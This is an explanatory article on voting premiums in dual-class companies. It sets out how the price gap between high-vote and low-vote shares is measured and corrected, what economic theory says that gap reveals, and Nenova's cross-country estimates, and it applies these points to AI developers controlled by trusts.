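# Voting premiums and the market price of separating control from cash-flow rights

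## What a voting premium is, and how it differs from the cost of equity

A voting premium is the extra price that investors pay for a share with many votes over a share in the same company with few or none. It can arise because an ordinary share combines two kinds of rights. The first, called cash-flow rights, are claims on dividends and on part of the proceeds if someone buys the company or winds it up. The second is the right to vote, above all in the election of the directors, who hire and dismiss the managers. In most companies every share carries both in the same proportion, so investors cannot tell from the share price what the vote alone is worth. A dual-class company has two or more classes of common shares with different numbers of votes per share. Where both classes trade, the difference between their prices is a rough estimate of the value of the votes.

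Economists mostly use that value to gauge how much controllers take for themselves and how well a country's law protects other shareholders. It also matters to companies that want to raise money from the public without giving the public control, because the price investors will pay for such shares determines how much the arrangement costs. Some developers of advanced AI, for example, have given a trust or a foundation power over the board while raising very large sums from investors.

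### How share classes split votes from money

Suppose a company issues 100 shares with ten votes each and 900 shares with one vote each, an example from the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Holders of the ten-vote shares own a tenth of the equity but cast 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%. If the other 900 shares carried no votes, that tenth of the equity would have all the votes. The OECD tracks company law in 52 jurisdictions and reports that 60% of them let companies issue shares with different voting power, up from 44% in 2020. That count includes jurisdictions that allow only extra votes for long-held shares.

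The most common dual-class structure in the United States has one class of shares with one vote each, which the public trades, and another with ten votes each, which insiders hold and nobody trades. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, review data on US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, whose insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. The wedge is the controller's share of the votes minus its share of the cash-flow rights, so it averaged about 20 percentage points in these companies. It is larger at SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. SpaceX's public shares carry one vote and its insiders' shares carry ten, so Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes with about 42% of the cash-flow rights. Adams and Ferreira also found that about 35% of the companies that listed in the United States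 in 2025 had unequal votes, up from roughly 10% in 2000.

Measuring a voting premium requires market prices for both share classes, but in most US dual-class companies only the low-vote class trades. Bigelli and Croci (2011), in *Am I right or am I right?*, cite a count of 362 US dual-class companies in which only the low-vote class traded at 278, or about three quarters. US estimates therefore come from the minority of companies whose insiders let the high-vote shares trade too.

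### The formula and its corrections

Write H for the price of a high-vote share and L for the price of a low-vote share. The voting premium is the gap as a fraction of the low-vote price:

premium = (H − L) / L

This plain version works when the low-vote share has no votes and both classes receive the same dividends, but often one of those conditions fails.

Take votes first. If the low-vote share has one vote and the high-vote share ten, the low-vote price already contains a little voting value, and the gap between the two prices reflects nine votes, not ten. Guadalupe and Pérez-González (2010), in *Competition and Private Benefits of Control*, a study of 586 companies in 16 countries, used a corrected version:

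premium = (H − L) / (L − r × H)

Here r is the number of votes on a low-vote share divided by the number on a high-vote share. Suppose the high-vote share has ten votes and the low-vote share has one. If each price is the sum of a cash-flow part c, the same for both classes, and a price v for each vote, then H is c + 10v and L is c + v. The numerator is then 9v and the denominator 0.9c, so the ratio is 10v/c, the value of all ten votes relative to the cash-flow part. At prices of $52 and $50, the plain premium is 4% and the corrected one about 4.5%. When the low-vote share has no votes, r is zero and the corrected formula reduces to the plain one.

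Dividends can matter much more, because many companies compensate holders of low-vote shares with a larger payout, which raises L and hides part of what the votes are worth. Most Italian companies, for example, kept terms from an older law that give a non-voting share a yearly dividend larger than the voting share's by at least 2% of the share's par value. Bigelli and Croci correct for this by subtracting the present value of the extra dividends, discounted at the cost of equity, from the non-voting price before comparing it with the voting price. Suppose both classes trade at $50, and the non-voting share pays an extra 20 cents a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, the extra dividends are worth $2, so the voting share's cash-flow rights are worth $48 and its vote is worth $2. The correction raises the premium from zero to 4%. Across all the Italian dual-class companies in Bigelli and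 Croci's 1999–2008 sample, it raised the average premium from 20.4% to 35.6%.

American data show the same effect without any discounting. Cox and Roden, in *The Source of Value of Voting Rights and Related Dividend Promises*, followed 98 US companies from 1984 to 1999. High-vote shares traded 11.1% above low-vote shares when both classes had a right to equal dividends, but only 3.8% above when the company promised the low-vote class more, typically 110% of the other class's dividend. A comparison of countries or periods that ignores dividend terms can therefore attribute a small premium to a low value of votes when the cause is a higher dividend on the low-vote shares. Neither correction accounts for liquidity. High-vote shares often trade thinly, which makes them harder to sell and can lower their price for reasons unrelated to control.

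### Premium, discount and required return

Votes are worth paying for partly because control brings private benefits, which are gains that go to whoever controls a company and are not shared with other holders. They range from prestige and a secure salary to self-dealing, as when a company overpays a supplier that its controller owns. A small investor who buys a few high-vote shares gets none of these benefits, but can hope for an extra payment if rivals compete for control and need the votes. Zingales (1995), in *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?*, found that US vote prices fit that explanation. Some private benefits are not reflected in market prices. In their earlier survey, *One Share, One Vote*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) give the example of a founder who enjoys running the company. Buyers don't pay for that pleasure because it can't be transferred to them, so Adams and Ferreira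 conclude that measured private benefits are best read as lower bounds.

The control discount is a different quantity. It is how much less outside investors pay for a company's shares than they would if the same company were under different control. Researchers can't observe that alternative, so they estimate the discount from similar companies or from how a share price changes when control changes.

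The cost of equity is different again: it is the yearly return that investors require to hold a company's shares. For a share with a constant expected payout, the link to the price is simple:

price = expected yearly payout / required return

A controller can lower the share price by leaving less money for outside shareholders, which reduces the numerator of this fraction without raising the cost of equity. A controller can also lower the price by making the shares riskier or less attractive to own, which increases the denominator by raising the cost of equity.

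Suppose investors expect a share to pay $5 a year forever and require a 10% return, so the share is worth $50. If they then learn that a controller will divert a fifth of the payout, they expect $4 a year, still require 10%, and pay $40 for a low-vote share. High-vote shares receive the same $4 but trade at $40.40, because their votes might be worth something in a takeover. The voting premium is 40 cents on $40, or 1%. The control discount is $10 on $50, or 20%. The cost of equity is still 10%, because an investor who pays $40 expects to receive $4 a year.

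In another version, the controller diverts nothing and the payout stays at $5, but investors require an 11% return, so the price is $45.45. If the controller is the reason for the extra percentage point, this is also a control discount, of about 9%, but it comes entirely from a higher cost of equity. The voting premium could be zero, since both classes carry the same payout and risk.

| | No diversion | Controller diverts a fifth | Investors require 11% |
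|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payout per share | $5 | $4 | $5 |
| Cost of equity | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Price of a low-vote share | $50 | $40 | $45.45 |
| Control discount | none | 20% | 9% |
| Shares sold to raise $1 billion | 20 million | 25 million | 22 million |

The last row matters to a company that needs to raise money, and it takes payouts as they will stand after the sale. Diversion forces the company to sell a quarter more shares than it otherwise would, and the higher required return forces it to sell a tenth more. In this example, diversion costs the company more than the higher required return does, even though diversion leaves the cost of equity unchanged.

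The voting premium misses nearly all of this because it compares two shares in one company under one controller. Anything the controller does that hurts both classes equally lowers both prices and largely drops out of the ratio. In the example, a 1% premium would be much the same whether the controller diverted nothing or half.

There is some evidence that real markets can behave like the middle column. In the 2026 survey, Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter of 2,622 US companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, including 253 dual-class companies. The dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings than the others, both at listing and in each of the next five years, but their later stock returns were not abnormally low. Smart and colleagues concluded that the insiders who sold shares at listing bore the cost once, through the lower price.

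Writers on corporate governance do not always distinguish lower expected cash flows from a higher required return. Adams and Ferreira, in their 2007 survey, warn that if controllers cannot commit to leaving outside shareholders' money alone, investors may require a return so high that few projects get outside funding. This can be read from the company's side. An issuer that sells a share for $40 and thinks of it as a claim on $5 a year will feel that it pays 12.5% for its money. The buyer expects $1 of that $5 to be diverted, so the expected return is $4 a year, or 10%. An analyst who ignores the diversion and divides the $5 forecast by the market price will wrongly include the extra 2.5 points in the cost of equity.

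### Control by a trust or foundation

In most of the research, the controller is a founder, a family or a parent company, but it can also be a trust or foundation, which has a stated purpose and no private owners. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up such a body to elect directors. A controlling foundation may own much of the company's equity and fund itself from the dividends. A trust may instead have the right to choose directors but no claim on the company's cash, so the wedge between its voting rights and cash-flow rights equals its entire share of the votes.

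Holding votes without cash-flow rights is not new. In their 2007 survey, Adams and Ferreira describe US bank trust departments, which could vote shares whose dividends belonged to their clients. Some of those shares were in the bank itself. A 1966 congressional study found that 210 of the 300 largest banks held an average of 8% of their own stock this way. These votes served the bank's managers rather than a public mission, so the parallel is mostly limited to the mechanism.

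The size of the controller's stake determines how much it loses when the company forgoes profit. A foundation with 40% of the cash-flow rights loses 40 cents of every dollar that the company gives up for its mission, while a trust with no stake loses nothing. Outside shareholders lose the same amount whether the company delays a profitable product for the sake of safety or a founder pockets the money, and investors who foresee the delay will pay less for the shares. A founder who sells shares cheaply because buyers expect diversion gets some of the money back later as private benefits, but early investors and employees who sell shares in a trust-controlled company do not.

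### The inference from small premiums

Estimates of what votes are worth vary enormously with the method, from an average of 0.02% of the share price to 42% in the 40 studies that Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026), in *The Voting Premium*, review, but in several rich countries with strong investor protection they are low. Nenova's estimates for 1997, which McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights* reprints, are 2.0% for the United States, 1.0% for Sweden and 0.8% for Denmark. (Nenova measured the votes of a controlling block as a percentage of the company's whole market value, so these are not quite the premium defined above.)

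Voting premiums this small are a good reason to think that a mission-bound controller would cost a company little. When both classes of a dual-class company are traded, investors can choose on the same day between a share with a strong vote and a share with a weak one. If they will pay only 1% or 2% more for the strong vote, they must think they lose very little by going without it. A company that gives the deciding votes to a trust therefore takes from its investors only something they barely value, so they should pay nearly as much for its shares as for any other company's and require nearly the same return. A trust also has no owner to enrich, which removes the most familiar motive for diverting company assets. Investors already hand over control on a huge scale. SpaceX, for example, raised more than $85 billion from buyers who got almost no say in how Musk runs it.

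The price of a vote is weak evidence of how investors price a controller. An investor who picks the low-vote share gives up a vote that would probably never have decided anything, in a company whose controller stays the same either way. Levit and colleagues similarly note that the price gap between two traded classes measures the value of one additional vote, which can be close to zero even when voting rights as a whole are worth a great deal. Investors in a trust-controlled developer instead have to price how much the trust's decisions will reduce their payouts over the life of the company, and whether they want a higher return for bearing the uncertainty about those decisions.

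## What economic theory says a price gap between share classes reveals

The idea that small investors pay for votes because rivals for control may one day need them goes back to Grossman and Hart (1988) and to Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*. In their account, an incumbent and a rival who both want to run the company differ in how much cash they would generate for all shareholders and how much they would gain privately from control. Neither can win without votes, so the contest forces them to pass some of those private gains on to voting shareholders.

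### A contest for control

Suppose a company has 100 voting shares and 100 non-voting shares. Under the incumbent, the cash-flow rights of each share are worth $50, and the incumbent gets private benefits worth $200 in total. A rival would run the company a little worse, at $48 a share, but would get private benefits worth $500. Both bid for the voting shares. The incumbent can pay at most $52 a share, which is $50 plus the $200 in private benefits spread over 100 voting shares. By the same calculation, the rival can pay $53. The rival wins by bidding a little over $52, and the non-voting shares are then worth $48. Holders of voting shares therefore get about $4 more per share, a premium of about 8% over the non-voting price.

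The rival's private benefits are $5 per voting share, but the vote holders got only $4 because the rival just had to beat the incumbent's limit. If the incumbent had no private benefits, $2 would have been enough.

The contest also gave control to the rival even though the company, counting private benefits, is worth $10,200 under the incumbent and only $10,100 under the rival. If all 200 shares had carried votes, the rival could have paid at most $50.50 a share against the incumbent's $51, and would have lost. Harris and Raviv derived conditions under which one vote per share, with a simple majority, is the best rule for society. They also showed that an entrepreneur would rather issue one security with only votes and another with only cash-flow rights.

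### The chance that a vote decides

Zingales traced the price of a vote to two quantities, which give a rough formula:

premium ≈ (chance that outside votes become decisive) × (what a bidder would then pay for them)

The payment is the extra amount a bidder pays per high-vote share, as a percentage of the low-vote price. Suppose investors see a 3% chance that a future fight for control will be decided by the votes in public hands, and expect a bidder to pay 30% extra for them if it is. Ignoring the time until the contest, the premium should be 3% × 30%, or 0.9%. That is about as small as the Scandinavian figures that make outside control look cheap, yet the bidder expects to take a great deal out of the company. A 30% chance of a contest in which a bidder pays only 3% extra also gives 0.9%, so investors couldn't tell the two companies apart from the price gap alone.

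In Zingales's US data, simple proxies for the two quantities explained at most 30% of the variation in voting premiums.

The payment depends on the mix of voting and non-voting shares as well as the size of the private benefits. With 50 voting and 150 non-voting shares in the earlier example, the same private benefits would be worth twice as much per vote, and the premium would rise from about 8% to 12.5%. Caprio and Croci, in *The Determinants of the Voting Premium in Italy*, found that from 1977 to 2003, Italian companies with more non-voting shares per voting share had higher premiums.

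### When nobody can outvote the controller

Suppose one holder has 60% of the votes and does not want to sell. No bidder can gain control by buying the rest, so outside votes have no chance of becoming decisive. The premium is therefore zero, however much the controller takes. Caprio and Croci likewise predict, based on earlier research, that the remaining votes should be worth next to nothing once the largest holder has more than 50%. Even below 50%, they expect a larger stake to lower the premium because it deters bidders.

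Controllers value votes more than anyone, but they may not buy enough to raise the market price to what votes are worth to them. A holder who already has a secure majority gains little from more votes. Hauser and Lauterbach (2000), in *The Value of Voting Rights to Majority Shareholders*, add that insiders often have to agree among themselves before they trade, and may already have too much of their wealth in the company. When controllers don't buy for these reasons, the market price reflects what a vote is worth to a small investor.

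A trust can make a company harder to take over than a majority stake does. A founder with 60% of the votes may die, divorce or accept a good offer. But a bidder cannot buy control from a trust that elects the directors under the company's charter and has no power to sell that right.

Actual premiums do not fall to zero as consistently as the theory predicts. Hauser and Lauterbach studied 67 Israeli companies that unified their share classes into one between 1990 and 1996. Before the change, majority holders had 76.7% of the votes on average, yet the high-vote shares traded at an average premium of 50%, with a median of 21%. Italian evidence also fits the theory poorly, since Caprio and Croci found higher premiums in family-controlled companies, mainly where the family's stake was large.

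Some of this may be because the control was less secure than it looked. Hauser and Lauterbach added together the stakes of everyone with more than 5%, along with those of relatives, directors and executives, and the members of such a group can disagree. Votes can also earn money without a contest for control. In most of the Israeli unifications, the company gave holders of high-vote shares free extra shares as compensation, so an investor could reasonably pay more for votes in the hope of compensation even when the controller's position was secure. For Italy, Caprio and Croci suggest that families respond to a possible threat by buying more voting shares, which pushes up the price. Theory therefore predicts a zero premium only when there is a majority holder and outside shareholders have no way to earn money from their votes.

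### Where control is open to challenge

A low premium is more reassuring when outsiders can win control. If investors see a 50% chance of a decisive contest and the premium is only 1%, the formula implies that they expect bidders to pay just 2% extra. Unless they expect a bidder with no competition, there can't be much for a controller to take. A low premium is therefore decent evidence of low private benefits at a company with no large shareholder, an ordinary charter and active bidders.

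A high premium shows the minimum payment investors expect voting shares to receive in a control contest, even when nobody knows the chance of a contest, because a probability can't exceed one. Zingales (1994), in *The Value of the Voting Right*, found a premium of 82% on the Milan Stock Exchange. If takeovers explain it, investors expected a payment of at least 82% of the low-vote price, and more if they thought a contest uncertain. Zingales inferred that private benefits were enormous, and a case study suggested that they could easily exceed 60% of the value of the non-voting equity. A low premium doesn't rule out a large payment, because investors may think a contest is unlikely.

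Another approach is to hold the chance of a contest roughly constant. Guadalupe and Pérez-González had no good data on that chance, so they mostly looked at changes within the same companies and assumed that each company's chance of a contest stayed the same. Premiums fell when governments removed barriers to competition, most of all in countries with a weak rule of law, probably because competition leaves insiders with less to take. Deregulation might also attract bidders, but that would push premiums up, so private benefits may have fallen more than the prices indicate.

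Takeovers can't explain the whole premium. Levit and colleagues used seven studies to estimate what holders of high-vote shares could expect to gain from them. They multiplied the extra amount that bidders offered for these shares by how often dual-class companies were acquired. This gave 6.08%, only about a quarter of the average market premium of 22.49%. They call the takeover figure approximate, and it ignores discounting and any acquisitions after the studies ended. They also cite Maynes (1996), who looked at companies that adopted coattails, which are rules that guarantee every share class the same treatment in a takeover. The premium at those companies fell by only about two percentage points, from 8.22%. Takeover gains don't seem to explain Italy's 82% premium either. It dates from before 1992, when, according to Caprio and Croci, Italian controllers sold out in private deals that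 paid small holders of voting shares nothing extra.

### A premium without takeovers

Levit and colleagues therefore built a model in which nobody takes over anything. A company has a great many small shareholders and one blockholder, an investor with a large stake but less than a majority. Every share has one vote. The shareholders are about to vote on a proposal, perhaps a merger or a climate policy, and they disagree about it. To each of them a share is worth

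v₀ + (θ + b) × d

Here v₀ is the value of a share without the proposal, and d is 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. The variable θ is +1 if the proposal is good for the company and −1 if it is bad, but nobody yet knows which. The last term, b, is the shareholder's own leaning, which is positive if they favour the proposal and negative if they dislike it. Leanings can come from beliefs, politics, taxes or how long a shareholder plans to hold the shares.

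The blockholder moves first, choosing how many shares to buy or sell. The small shareholders then trade, taking the price as given. Because large positions are costly for them, they sell more shares only at a higher price. After trading, everyone sees the same signal about θ, such as a report from a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Each shareholder votes yes if the signal plus their own leaning is at least zero.

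Levit and colleagues define the median voter as the shareholder whose vote matches the result whatever the signal is. This shareholder's opinion is enough to describe the outcome of the vote.

A made-up example shows how trading changes who the median voter is. A company has 100 shares, and a proposal needs 50 votes to pass. Leanings are measured in hundredths. The blockholder has 20 shares and a leaning of +35. Small shareholders own the other 80, and their leanings are spread evenly from −40 to +40, one share per point. The blockholder needs 30 more votes, so the median voter is the small shareholder at +10, whose support is enough to pass the proposal. If the blockholder buys ten shares from the strongest opponents, it needs only 20 more votes, and the median voter moves to +20. Buying ten shares evenly from all small shareholders would have moved the median voter only to +17. In the model,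 the blockholder does buy disproportionately from opponents, because they value the shares least and so are the most willing to sell.

Buying also has a cost, since each purchase pushes up the price. Levit and colleagues define the voting premium as the price of a share minus the price it would have if the decision followed the same rule but no trade could change that rule. Apart from a scaling factor for trading costs, it equals

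(how far one more share moves the median voter) × (gain in the value of the blockholder's stake − change in the cost of the shares bought)

Both the gain and the change in cost come from moving the median voter. In a version of the model with voting and non-voting shares, the price gap between the two classes takes the same form.

### Zero and negative premiums

Suppose the blockholder in the example buys 25 shares from opponents, bringing its stake to 45. The five small shares above +35 bring the total to 50 whenever the blockholder votes yes, and the proposal fails whenever the blockholder votes no. The blockholder is now the median voter without owning a majority. A 46th share would not change the decision, so the voting premium is zero. But the 25 shares moved the decision from +10 to +35, a change the blockholder may have valued very highly.

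The premium reflects only the value of one additional vote and leaves out the value of the votes the buyer already has, which is one reason why premiums in sales of whole blocks measure something different. Voting power can even rise while the premium falls, because a blockholder who is close to deciding every vote gains less from another one. If votes trade separately from shares, for instance through share lending, small shareholders will give them up for almost nothing because they know that a single small vote never changes the result. The price of a vote sold without the share can then be zero while voting shares still trade at a premium.

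A negative premium arises when small shareholders gain more from the blockholder's purchases than the blockholder does. For example, suppose the blockholder mildly dislikes a management proposal. A minority of small shareholders hate it so much that the average small shareholder is more hostile to it than the blockholder, but the median voter is more favourable than either. Each share the blockholder buys makes the proposal less likely to pass, which raises the value of the shares more for the average small shareholder than for the blockholder, so sellers ask for a higher price. The blockholder therefore buys fewer shares than if the shares carried no votes, and the voting shares trade at a discount. Researchers had usually attributed such discounts to thin trading in high-vote shares.

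The model's most important result for trust control is that the premium is zero when all small shareholders have the same leaning, even if the blockholder wants something quite different. The median voter is then always a small shareholder, and replacing one with another makes no difference. Levit and colleagues give the example of a blockholder who could dilute the company's assets if a proposal passed. All the small shareholders would lose equally, and their votes would still carry no premium. The premium can therefore fail to reflect private benefits altogether, because it depends on disagreements among small shareholders, for example over social questions or taxes.

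Small shareholders can benefit even when the voting premium is high. If a proposal needs a supermajority, it can fail even though the average shareholder wants it. A blockholder who favors the proposal more strongly will pay more for votes and may bring the decision closer to what the average shareholder prefers, in which case the premium and small shareholders' gains rise together.

Blockholders who disagree will bid against one another for influence, and the more they disagree, the higher the premium. *The Voting Premium of Stock* (Levit and colleagues, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, relates this to evidence that votes are worth little when ownership is very dispersed or when one holder has a majority, and more in between.

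### From a minority blockholder to a trust

These results don't apply directly to a trust-controlled company, because Levit and colleagues assume that there is no controlling shareholder and that their blockholder can never pass or block a proposal alone. Their definition of the premium still applies. It compares the price of a share with the price it would have if trades could not affect the decision, and they note that this hypothetical case also describes a company whose board and managers decide by a rule that doesn't depend on who owns the shares. A company whose board is appointed by a trust that ignores shareholders would fit that description. The two prices would then be the same, so the premium would be zero however much the trust's decisions reduced payouts.

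The argument is weaker where outside shareholders keep some influence. They may still vote on mergers or charter changes, for example. In the model, a premium can appear even when a company has a controlling shareholder, if a majority of the other shareholders must approve the proposal. Trustees may also listen to investors. Levit and colleagues analyse a version in which managers decide but give some weight to the welfare of whoever owns the shares after trading, and they again find a premium with similar properties. A small positive premium in a trust-controlled company could therefore reflect the influence that outside investors still have, and it would be weak evidence of what they lost when the trust took control.

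### Why separation might help

Some theorists argue that separating votes from cash-flow rights can make a company more valuable by making its controller easier to replace. In their 2026 survey, Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) in which private information is the obstacle to replacement.

Suppose an incumbent manager owns half of a company and controls it. She knows whether it is worth $80 million or $120 million under her management, while outsiders think the two equally likely. A better manager would add $10 million in either case, and neither of them gets any private benefits. To take control, he has to buy her half. He won't pay more than $55 million, because he would own half of a company worth $110 million on average under his management. If the company is worth $120 million under hers, she won't accept less than $60 million for her half, so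 she keeps control even though he would run it better.

If all the votes instead belong to shares with only a tenth of the cash-flow rights, she can sell those shares and keep her other 40%. That 40% gains $4 million if he takes over, so she will accept as little as $8 million for the voting shares, even though they are worth $12 million to her as things stand. He values them at $11 million on average, so the deal goes through. Her private knowledge matters less to the price because fewer cash-flow rights change hands.

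Adams and Ferreira also discuss At, Burkart and Lee (2011), who similarly conclude that letting control trade separately from cash-flow rights may make efficient takeovers more likely in companies with many small shareholders. The survey cites some supporting evidence from Bauguess and colleagues (2012), who found that control became more likely to change hands after insiders reduced their cash-flow rights but kept their votes.

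Burkart and Lee (2007), in *The One Share - One Vote Debate*, an earlier survey of the theory, are less favourable to separation in companies that already have a controlling shareholder. The value of a controlling block includes all of the private benefits but only part of the cash flows. For example, a buyer might destroy $100 million of a company's value but get $15 million more in private benefits than the present controller. If the controlling block carries 10% of the cash-flow rights, its share of the loss is $10 million, which is less than the $15 million gain, so the two sides can agree on a price. If it carries 50%, its share of the loss is $50 million, and there is no deal. Burkart and Lee conclude that one vote per share leads to better transfers of control in such companies than any other arrangement.

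They see more use for separating control from cash-flow rights in companies with no large holder. In those companies, each small shareholder may refuse to sell for less than the full value that a good bidder would create, which leaves the bidder with no profit. Separation eases that problem.

Theories about easier transfers apply poorly to a trust, because they assume a controller who will sell. A trust that exists to protect a mission has little reason to sell and may not have the power to. Its rights look more like what Burkart and Lee call priority shares, which give their holders special powers over particular decisions. Burkart and Lee group priority shares with voting ceilings, as devices that protect incumbent managers from outside investors. That description fits somewhat less well when the trust can dismiss the managers itself.

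The argument about slow projects fits a trust better. A manager who could lose control halfway through a project has a reason to choose a quicker one, even if the slow one is worth more. Adams and Ferreira cite Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) for a formal version of the idea that secure control gives a visionary the room a good idea sometimes needs. They also point out that any arrangement that protects visionaries who are right will also protect those who are wrong. If a trust's protection raises the company's eventual payouts, both share classes gain, and the premium doesn't measure that gain either.

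## Price gaps between high-vote and low-vote shares across countries

In theory, votes might be cheap either because a controller can take little from the company or because small shareholders' votes have little chance of deciding who controls it. Comparing countries may help to distinguish these explanations, because some legal systems make it much harder than others to take money out of a company. Nenova's *The Value of Corporate Voting Rights and Control* (2003), the best-known comparison, covers 661 dual-class companies in 18 countries in 1997.

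### What Nenova measured

Plain voting premiums are hard to compare across countries. A high-vote share may carry one vote in Italy and ten in Sweden, and companies issue the two classes in very different proportions. Nenova instead estimated what half of a company's votes were worth, on the assumption that half is enough for control, and divided that by the market value of the whole company:

value of control votes = (price of one vote × half of all votes) / market value of all shares

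The price of one vote is the gap between the two share prices divided by the difference in their votes.

Nenova's measure, the value of half a company's votes as a share of its market value, can be much smaller than the voting premium. Suppose a company has 20 million shares with ten votes each, trading at $53.25, and 80 million shares with one vote each, trading at $50. The voting premium is 6.5%. Investors pay $3.25 more for nine extra votes, so each vote is worth about 36 cents. Half of the 280 million votes are then worth about $51 million, only 1% of the company's market value of just over $5 billion. Nenova's figure for Sweden is also 1%, but this doesn't mean that Swedish investors paid only 1% more for a high-vote share.

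Gineika and Kropaitė (2008), in *The Value of Control*, a student thesis that applies the same measure to later data, set out what goes into it:

value of control votes = chance of a change of control × (benefits of control − cost of holding the block) + extra dividends on high-vote shares

To make countries comparable, Nenova adjusted for the chance of a takeover, the cost of holding a block of shares, dividends and liquidity. A block is costly to hold because it ties up a lot of money in one company and is hard to sell. Suppose control brings benefits worth 20% of the company's market value, the block costs 4% of that value to hold, and there is a 10% chance that control changes hands. Control is then worth 16% to whoever has it, but the control votes are worth only 1.6%. If the low-vote shares also pay extra dividends worth 2% of the company's market value, the unadjusted figure is −0.4%.

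### The country figures

The table gives Nenova's averages as McGraw Hill reprints them, except that Hong Kong has a minus sign, explained below. The last column uses Bigelli and Croci's survey of dividend rules to indicate how much the measured value of votes would rise after correcting for extra dividends on low-vote shares. A dash marks countries outside their survey.

| Country | Legal tradition | Control votes, % of company's market value | Rise if corrected for dividends |
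|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | French | 36.4 | – |
| Italy | French | 29.4 | large |
| South Korea | German | 28.9 | moderate |
| France | French | 28.1 | moderate |
| Australia | common law | 23.2 | slight |
| Brazil | French | 23.2 | slight |
| Chile | French | 23.1 | – |
| United Kingdom | common law | 9.6 | none |
| Germany | German | 9.5 | large |
| South Africa | common law | 6.7 | – |
| Norway | Scandinavian | 5.8 | none |
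| Switzerland | German | 5.4 | none |
| Canada | common law | 2.8 | negligible |
| United States | common law | 2.0 | negligible |
| Sweden | Scandinavian | 1.0 | none |
| Denmark | Scandinavian | 0.8 | none |
| Hong Kong | common law | −2.9 | – |
| Finland | Scandinavian | −5.0 | slight |

The reprint of Nenova's study gives 28.9% for South Korea, but Gineika and Kropaitė attribute a figure of 48% to the same study. The published figure is almost certainly 28.9%, because Adams and Ferreira's 2007 survey reports that Nenova's country averages range from −5% in Finland to 36.5% in Mexico. A figure of 48% is also hard to believe because if half of the votes were worth 48% of a company, all of them would be worth 96%, leaving 4% for every claim on dividends and sale proceeds. The 48% figure may come from a draft, since Gineika and Kropaitė also cite a 2000 version of the study.

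For Hong Kong, the reprint gives 2.9%, while Gineika and Kropaitė give −2.88%. The digits match after rounding, so one source probably has the wrong sign. A minus sign is easier to drop than to add by mistake, which suggests the error is in the reprint. Either way, the figure is close to zero.

The high figures are also uncertain. If Italy's 29.4% came straight from the formula, voting shares would have had to trade at least 143% above non-voting ones, whereas Zingales found a premium of 82% in earlier Milan data. The premium may have been higher in 1997, or Nenova's adjustments may have raised the figure. Averages can also depend heavily on a few companies. In Guadalupe and Pérez-González's data for 1990 to 2003, the mean voting premium was 33%, but the median was 6.8%. The broad ranking of countries is therefore safer to use than the exact percentages.

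### Law, charters and competition

Nenova found that law and company charters together explained 68% of the variation in the value of control votes. The legal factors were the general legal environment, law enforcement, investor protection and takeover rules. Votes were worth less where enforcement was strong and the rules favored investors, presumably because controllers in those countries could take less from their companies.

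The averages by legal tradition roughly fit this account. They are 28% for the five countries with French civil law, about 15% for the three with German civil law, 7% for the six with common law and under 1% for the four Scandinavian ones. Gantenbein, Kind and Poltera (2016), in *Corporate Governance and the Market Value of Shareholder Voting Rights*, also found the highest values in Europe under French civil law, followed by German. But they found lower values under common law than under Scandinavian law, the reverse of Nenova's order. There are also exceptions within the groups, such as Australia, which has the same figure as Brazil even though few people would expect its courts to protect investors as badly.

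Nenova found that votes were worth less in companies whose charters gave the controller extra power. Adams and Ferreira interpret this to mean that charter provisions can replace votes in keeping control. If a charter already keeps rivals out, the controller has less use for votes and rivals have less reason to buy them. A low price for votes then reflects protection of the controller rather than of investors. The same would apply to a trust with a charter right to elect directors, so the part of the 68% that comes from charters is not evidence that a trust would cost investors little.

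The effect of good law on voting premiums is also hard to separate from the effects of other things that tend to come with it. Across the 16 countries that Guadalupe and Pérez-González studied, voting premiums had a correlation of −0.40 with the rule of law and −0.48 with competition in product markets. Sixteen countries are too few to separate their effects reliably. The better evidence for competition comes from changes within the same companies over time, which a country's fixed characteristics cannot explain.

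### How extra dividends hide the value of a vote

Italian non-voting shares carry an extra dividend, which Bigelli and Croci found averaged about 3% of the share's par value, the nominal amount printed in the charter. Most of these shares also have a minimum dividend that the company must pay before voting shares get anything, and a right to some of the minimum dividends missed in bad years.

In a company whose shares have a par value of €1, for example, a non-voting share pays an extra 3 cents a year. At a discount rate of 7.5%, this privilege is worth €0.40. If the non-voting share trades at €2.00 and the voting share at €1.80, the plain premium is −10%, which would suggest that the vote has negative value. But without its privilege, the non-voting share would be worth €1.60, and the voting share's cash-flow rights are worth the same amount. The other €0.20 of the voting share's price is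 the value of the vote, or 10% of the non-voting price.

The result depends on the discount rate. Extra dividends are fairly safe, so investors may discount them at a lower rate than the rest of the share's payout. At 5%, the privilege is worth €0.60 and the vote €0.40, or 20% of the non-voting price. When Bigelli and Croci replaced the cost of equity with the yield on Italian government bonds, the average value of votes rose.

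The bias also changes with share prices, because the extra dividend is a percentage of par value. If both shares cost five times as much and the par value were still €1, the correction at 7.5% would add four percentage points instead of 20. A stock market boom can therefore raise the plain premium even if the vote is still worth the same fraction of the share price.

The dividend privileges of low-vote shares differ widely between countries. German non-voting shares usually have a minimum dividend of between 2% and 10% of face value, and they gain votes if the company fails to pay it for two years in a row. In France, the dividend on a non-voting share must be at least 7.5% of face value and at least as high as the dividend on a voting share. South Korean companies pay an extra 1% of face value on non-voting shares. In Sweden, Denmark and Norway, both classes normally receive the same dividend,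 and only a few Finnish companies pay more on the low-vote class. Extra dividends are therefore not the main reason why Nordic voting premiums look low. Fully correcting for dividend privileges would raise the premiums for Italy, Germany and France and make the Nordic ones look even lower in comparison.

### Thin trading and negative premiums

Shareholders can ignore their votes, so it seems odd that a vote would lower a share's price. Bigelli and Croci argue that when a country's average is negative, as Finland's is in Nenova's study, the measure must reflect something other than the value of votes.

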